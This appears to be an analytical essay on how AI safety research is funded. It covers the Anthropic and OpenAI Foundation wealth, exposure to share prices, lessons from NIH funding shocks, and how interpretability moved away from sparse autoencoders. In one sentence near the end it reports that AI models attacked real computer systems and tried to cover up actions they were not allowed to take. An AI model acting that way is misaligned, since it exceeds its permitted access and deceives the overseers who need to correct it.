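The next shock could be a large influx of money. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which appeared on 26 October 2026, states that each of the seven founders has pledged 80 percent of their personal equity to philanthropy. Sataua (2026) valued the pledges at $79.4 billion, based on the latest private share price, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Three weeks later the company sold its shares at $83 each, which raised the figure to about $112 billion.

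The pledges are not legally binding. The filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

At a price of $95 a share, the shares that employees have pledged are worth perhaps $23 billion and would draw company matches of about $53 billion. The company has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

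Little of this is earmarked for safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research inside the business because the work also has commercial value. It suggests that the fund might make large gifts to traditional nonprofits, pay groups of people directly, or help workers displaced by AI.

AI safety might gain more from the personal gifts. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety along with causes such as global health. If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over 20 years and a tenth of it went to safety, the field would get $560 million a year, almost exactly what all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

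The OpenAI Foundation is the other large source. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and AI resilience. The foundation's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation had begun the year with about $14 million on hand.

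The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away little of this wealth. It gave about $41 million in 2025, none of which Manifund counts as safety funding. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 community organisations, which its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes as working on local services, the arts and journalism. The $250 million that Manifund estimates for safety in 2026 would be about 0.15 percent of the foundation's stake.

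### How safety money follows share prices

The dollar value of a pledge of shares depends on the share price. Anthropic's founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so their 80 percent pledge covers about 1.35 billion, and its value changes by about $1.35 billion for each dollar the share price moves. The November prices come from Canelakes and from Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, and the December price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

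| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $111 billion |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $124 billion |

Between the last two dates, the pledge rose in value by about $13 billion, seven times what all the funders on Manifund's list combined are expected to give to safety in 2026. Nothing in safety research explains the increase.

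The Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive when prices rise, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to it for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rises by half and the board adds the shares, the fund grows from 5 percent of the old value to 7 percent of the new one, which is 2.1 times the original sum. If the value falls by half, the fund halves too.

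Existing funders have ties to the same companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The OpenAI Foundation and the funders that rely on these two men account for about 70 percent of expected funding for 2026. That share overstates how much the funding depends on these companies, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. He and Tuna also moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

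Some funders have tried to avoid conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient donates its equity in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the firms its policy grants might affect. This protects Coefficient's judgement, but it can't protect grantees whose other donors hold AI shares.

A serious AI accident could persuade people that safety research is urgent while also causing AI share prices to crash, wiping out much of the wealth meant to pay for that research. AI companies under pressure from investors might cut their own safety teams too. An accident could also lead governments to spend more, as Sputnik did, but a government programme takes years to set up, and safety researchers would need to be paid in the meantime.

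Donors could weaken the link by selling shares early and holding the proceeds in something safer, but most can't do so yet. Many Anthropic employees must wait until the spring of 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, and the founders face restrictions of up to a year from the offering. Coefficient is already funding organisations so that they have time to hire before the new money arrives. If the share price falls first, those organisations will have larger payrolls and depend even more on Coefficient.

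## What a funding shock would do to safety agendas

Nobody has measured what happens to AI safety researchers when a large funder stops funding them. Economists have measured the effect on other scientists, especially in biomedicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is by far the largest source of grants. Many biomedical laboratories depend on one NIH grant, much as many safety groups depend on Coefficient Giving.

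### When the money stops

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories whose NIH grants came through late. They linked university payroll records to tax data, and compared people whose laboratory had gone more than 30 days without money with people whose funding had continued. In laboratories with a single main grant, a gap raised the chance that a staff member had no job in the US by 3 percentage points, a 40 percent increase. About half of these additional people appear to have left the country permanently. The researchers found no such effect in laboratories with several grants, and professors largely kept their jobs.

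These grants were only delayed, so cancelling them would presumably have done more harm. The figure also leaves out people who left research for other work in the US.

Babina, He and colleagues studied larger cuts in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023). They followed about 18,000 people paid from research grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017, and picked out narrow fields where federal funding had suddenly dropped by at least 40 percent. The drops came from budget decisions and had little to do with how promising the research was, so they are good examples of funding shocks. Affected researchers published about 15 percent less, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more cited. The drops were temporary, but the researchers' own funding stayed lower for years. Almost all the damage fell on people who had no recent grant when the cut came.

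The Pentagon's withdrawal from university research in the 1970s is closer to AI's own history. Its funding for universities fell by nearly two thirds by the middle of the decade and never fully recovered, according to *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026). Young scientists it had funded in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon kept most of their AI money through these years, which suggests their position was unusual.

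### A boom that stopped

The NIH's budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Congress and the White House then all but froze it, and by 2007 it was worth 6.6 percent less than in 2004 after inflation. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen described the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008). The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily, but no faster than before the doubling. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 percent, yet applications rose because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007 they were submitting about two proposals for every award. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, 2012) found that researchers were spending significantly more time writing proposals than before the doubling.

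Much of the harm fell on young people whom the boom had attracted. Suppose a field grows from 100 to 200 researchers in five years, by 20 a year, and 5 percent leave every year. In the last year of growth it starts with 180 people, loses 9 and hires 29. If the budget then stays level, the field needs only 10 new people the next year. Openings fall by about two thirds without any budget cut, while students who started during the boom are still graduating.

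The danger to research is a fast rise in funding followed by a sudden stop. Booms can lower standards, as Roger Schank warned during the expert systems boom, but the NIH's young researchers were in trouble only once growth stopped, and Tham and colleagues found harm from funding gaps of little more than a month with no boom before them. AI safety may be heading for a rise and sudden stop, since its expected philanthropic funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, although some of that money covers several years.

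Slower growth in funding would make a sudden stop less painful, and Freeman and Van Reenen recommend it. Safety donors have a reason to reject this advice that biomedical funders lack, because if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, money that arrives gradually may arrive too late.

### The American cuts of 2025

Between February and August 2025 the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, about 48 percent of what it had awarded to those projects. Assistant professors, postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate) and doctoral students held 630 of the cancelled grants, just over a quarter. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early-career researchers suffered disproportionately, but its figures do not establish this because it does not compare that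 share with their share of all NIH grants. Full professors lost half of the money in their cancelled awards and assistant professors a third. A smaller loss may still have been more serious for a student with one grant, who has nothing to fall back on.

Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees in which 35 percent had regained all their funding after the initial cuts, 26 percent had regained some and 27 percent had regained none. More than a quarter of respondents had laid off lab members, according to the Partnership to End Addiction.

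Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, asked 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine about their plans. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. According to the Association of American Universities, the respondents came from 770 laboratories at 134 institutions, and the survey ran in March 2025. The news was most alarming then, and the earlier figure seems to depend on what people remembered feeling. The 22-point drop is also far larger than the 3 points of job losses that Tham and colleagues measured. People may carry out only some of their plans to leave, though the 2025 cuts were much worse than a late grant.

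### Scoring the safety agendas

Five features helped AI traditions outlast a loss of funding. Statistical speech recognition had several sponsors, so IBM could carry on when DARPA stopped funding the field. Neural networks were also studied in psychology, physics and engineering. The research was cheap enough to continue on small budgets, and Widrow's learning rule was used in commercial telephone equipment. Textbooks kept symbolic AI in teaching for decades.

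None of these features guarantees that a line of research will survive. Behaviour-based robotics had several sponsors and a commercial product, the Roomba, but other roboticists still absorbed it. Expert systems were widely sold when their market collapsed. The features help research continue, but they aren't evidence that it deserves to.

The table scores five safety agendas on each feature, with 2 for strong, 1 for partial and 0 for weak or absent. The scores are rough judgements. Adding them up treats the features as equally important, which the history of a few traditions can't confirm.

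| Agenda | Several sponsors | Host discipline | Low cost | Saleable product | Place in teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training methods | 2: rival AI companies | 2: machine learning | 0: large models and much computing | 2: part of every major chatbot | 2: standard in courses on language models | 8 |
| Interpretability | 2: companies, investors, DARPA, philanthropists | 2: machine learning | 1: cheap on small models, expensive on large ones | 1: a few early customers | 1: some courses | 7 |
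| Evaluations | 2: governments, companies, philanthropists | 1: software testing and computer security | 1: skilled staff and computing | 1: companies pay for some tests but also run their own | 1: ordinary benchmarks, rarely tests for deception | 6 |
| Governance | 1: mainly philanthropists, some governments | 2: law, economics, political science | 2: little besides salaries | 0: no obvious buyer | 1: some law and policy courses | 6 |
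| Theory of agents | 1: a few philanthropists, some public money | 1: philosophy, mathematics, economics | 2: little besides salaries | 0: no buyer | 0: almost none | 4 |

Total funding figures don't show which shock would hurt each agenda most. Losing Coefficient would barely affect work on alignment training, but a shortage of money at AI companies would hurt it. The reverse is true of governance research. A crash in AI shares would hurt both, because it would reduce the wealth of some philanthropists as well as the money available to AI companies.

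Theory of agents, often called "agent foundations", is already very small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists three active groups with 8 full-time staff in total, compared with ten interpretability organisations with 122 staff, 69 of them at Anthropic and Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. These numbers are estimates, mostly from team pages and LinkedIn, and some readers thought the company figures too low. Until 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had another 10 people working on agent foundations. The institute continued as an advocacy group, so a lack of money can't fully explain the change.

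If each of the remaining 8 researchers cost $200,000 a year, the agenda would cost $1.6 million a year. One modest donor could rescue it after a shock, but it could also lose most of its people if such a donor lost interest.

### One large funder or five

This illustration uses invented numbers for a field of 100 researchers who all cost the same. In the concentrated version, one funder pays for 60 of them and four small funders pay for 10 each. In the spread version, five funders pay for 20 each. Then the largest funder in the concentrated version, or any one funder in the spread version, halves its support. Each of the others can raise its support by up to a quarter.

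| | One funder gives 60% | Five equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who lose their funding | 30 | 10 |
| Places the other funders can pay for | 10 | 20 |
| Researchers left without funding | 20 | 0 |

The spread field does better partly because the cut is smaller, and partly because the remaining funders are big enough to make up the difference. If half of the 20 unfunded researchers left for good, the concentrated field would have 90 people. Technical safety staff have been growing by about 21 percent a year, according to the same analysis of the field's growth. At that pace, the field would be back to 100 in about seven months, but the newcomers would have less experience, and a shock that left a fifth of the field without funding would probably slow hiring.

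Funding cuts are rarely spread evenly. A funder that halves its support by dropping whole agendas could leave one of them with no researchers, as Good Ventures nearly did with research on digital minds. Research groups also need a minimum budget to operate. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) models American universities with such a minimum and finds that federal cuts would leave many professors below it.

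Having more funders makes a large loss less likely but does not reduce the average loss. Suppose every funder has a 5 percent chance of halving its support in any year, independently of the others. Before anyone steps in to help, both fields lose an average of 2.5 researchers a year. But the concentrated field has a 5 percent chance of losing 30 or more in any year. The spread field's chance is only about 0.1 percent, because three of its funders would have to cut support in the same year.

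The assumption that funders are independent of one another may not hold for AI safety. If all five funders held AI shares and halved their support after a crash, 50 researchers would lose their funding in either field, and no unaffected funder would be left to replace the money. Five donors who made their money in the same industry therefore offer much less protection than five independent ones.

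This arithmetic also gives the best case for relying on one committed donor. If the large funder has only a 2 percent chance of cutting, the concentrated field loses 1.6 researchers a year on average, fewer than a field with five less reliable funders would lose. History offers some support, since ARPA kept its main AI centres going for years and Open Philanthropy's grants kept some projects alive after FTX failed. But Open Philanthropy later left several smaller causes, even though its behaviour after FTX would have made it look reliable.

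A dominant funder can also influence research without cutting grants. In early 2025, a list of words that the US government disliked became public. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found that economists at universities that rely heavily on the National Science Foundation then sharply reduced their use of those words in sensitive contexts. Most safety donors are far more tolerant, but a researcher with nowhere else to apply still has a reason to guess what the donor wants to read.

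### When researchers change their minds

An agenda can also shrink because of its results. Interpretability has just been through such a change, and it happened while money was plentiful.

Researchers originally hoped to understand a neural network one unit, or "neuron", at a time. Then they found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept in a combination of neurons. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons allow three pairs, but 10,000 neurons allow about 50 million.

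A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the mixing. It converts the list of neuron activations at one point in the model into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then approximately rebuilds the original list from the few remaining entries. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of too many entries. If this works, each entry corresponds to one concept that a person can name. Early results were encouraging, and Astral Codex Ten reports that tens of millions of dollars followed.

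Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, pointed out that an autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations loses information the model uses. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers trained on labelled examples detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders. By the end of the year, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, had an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which uses lightweight tools on specific safety problems and does not aim for a complete account of the network.

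Several groups then returned to single neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, without the need to train a second network. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the last layer of a famous early image model had looked incoherent because of design flaws and weak tools, not superposition. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

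Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in networks being readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on a fellowship, found supporting evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Part 2* reports that chosen neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search.

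Researchers have not settled whether individual neurons are a practical basis for interpreting language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model and found that its prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment. In one family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The largest models, which matter most for safety, may therefore still be the hardest to interpret.

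A nonprofit, a start-up and a large AI company moved in the same direction within a year, mainly because of what their experiments showed, and no funder forced them to. Someone who counted only papers on sparse autoencoders might see a decline and wrongly blame money for it. If a funding shock had hit in the spring of 2025, however, sponsors could have treated doubts about this one method as evidence against interpretability as a whole, much as many people treated the proofs about simple perceptrons as evidence against neural networks.

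### Would companies or AI agents fill the gap?

AI companies would keep paying for some safety research if philanthropists stopped, because they need it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team had shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models write down less of their reasoning, so people who read it may miss more. Another is that models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the company had to find out why.

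These are serious safety problems, so this example counts against the idea that companies pay only for what sells. But the sponsor's immediate needs still changed the research. Most of the older agenda's value was more than 18 months away, and outside researchers had no say in the decision.

Babina and colleagues found that after the federal cuts, private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that received any, but researchers' total funding still fell by 14 percent. Researchers became about twice as likely to be named on a patent, but other scientists cited the extra patents less often. Of the patents owned by private firms, more than 40 percent belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance. If a company owns a safety method in the same way, the method may be used only on that company's models.

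Corporate funding can also give other sponsors a reason to withdraw. When DARPA's budget for computer science research at universities fell from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, the government cited higher corporate funding as one justification. The agendas at the bottom of the table would lose most from similar reasoning today. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses Goodfire's interpretability tools to detect personal information, but nobody sells research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off.

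AI agents might make a funding cut less harmful by doing research cheaply. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, discusses a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month, or 6 percent of the cost of a researcher at $200,000 a year. Shone and Dunlap have already used an agent to pick out promising neurons. A group that lost half its budget could perhaps keep much of its output by using agents, especially in theoretical work, where experiments need little computing.

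Even if AI agents did more of the research, people would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. Many agents run on the AI companies' own models, so a group that replaced its staff with agents would depend less on donors and more on the firms it is supposed to scrutinise. Agents also would not help the students and postdocs who leave when grants stop, and who would otherwise teach the next generation.

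### What protection would cost

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that funders add a small amount to each grant, which universities would save in a reserve to support researchers when budgets level off. In the field of 100 researchers, setting aside 5 percent of the money means paying for five fewer people every year. After 18 months the reserve could pay 30 people for three months, which would cover gaps of the length that did measurable damage in Tham and colleagues' study. Paying the same 30 people for a full year would take six years of saving. The reserve would have to avoid AI shares, or it would shrink when people needed it.

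Longer grants give researchers more security, but they are expensive to introduce. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and makes four-year grants that cost $1 million a year each. It normally starts 25 grants a year and has 100 running. If it decides to pay for all four years of every new grant at the start, it must still spend $75 million in the first year on grants it has already made, so it can afford only about 6 new ones. The number rises to 12 in the second year and 19 in the third, and returns to 25 in the fourth. Over the first three years, the funder supports 37 or 38 fewer new projects than it otherwise would have.

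The NIH has been making this accounting change, and Congress largely protected its budget. The agency issued 12,588 grants in 2025, down from an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025). Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that at one point in 2026 the NIH had made about half as many new grants as at the same point in 2025. Political delays and staff cuts also contributed to the drop. Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* makes the general point that a full budget can reach far fewer researchers.

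A long grant protects researchers only if the money has already reached them. Many of the NIH grants cancelled in 2025 still had years to run. Long grants also make it harder for funders to respond to evidence. A funder that committed in 2024 to five years of work on improving sparse autoencoders would have wanted some of that money back by 2026. Funding a team and letting it change its methods avoids much of this problem.

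In the illustration, adding funders helps most, but every funder needs staff who can judge technical work, and every application takes a researcher's time. The NIH's scientists wrote more proposals when money was short and they could least spare the time. A shared application form would save some of this effort. Donors whose wealth comes from outside AI would add more protection than another AI founder giving the same amount.

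University posts address several weaknesses at once, because a professor has a salary, a host discipline and students. The NIH gaps also hurt professors least. Creating posts takes years, though, and universities can stop hiring quickly. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* describes how the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California froze hiring within ten days of each other in March 2025. A donor can avoid this by endowing a post. If an endowment pays out 4 percent a year, a post costing $250,000 a year needs $6.25 million, which would fund the same post for 25 years if spent directly.

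That is a serious drawback for donors who think the next five years matter most. The approach makes more sense for theory of agents and governance research, which need little besides salaries and have no customers to provide income. Interpretability and evaluation teams need access to the newest models and a lot of computing power, which few universities can provide, so a cash reserve would probably help them more.
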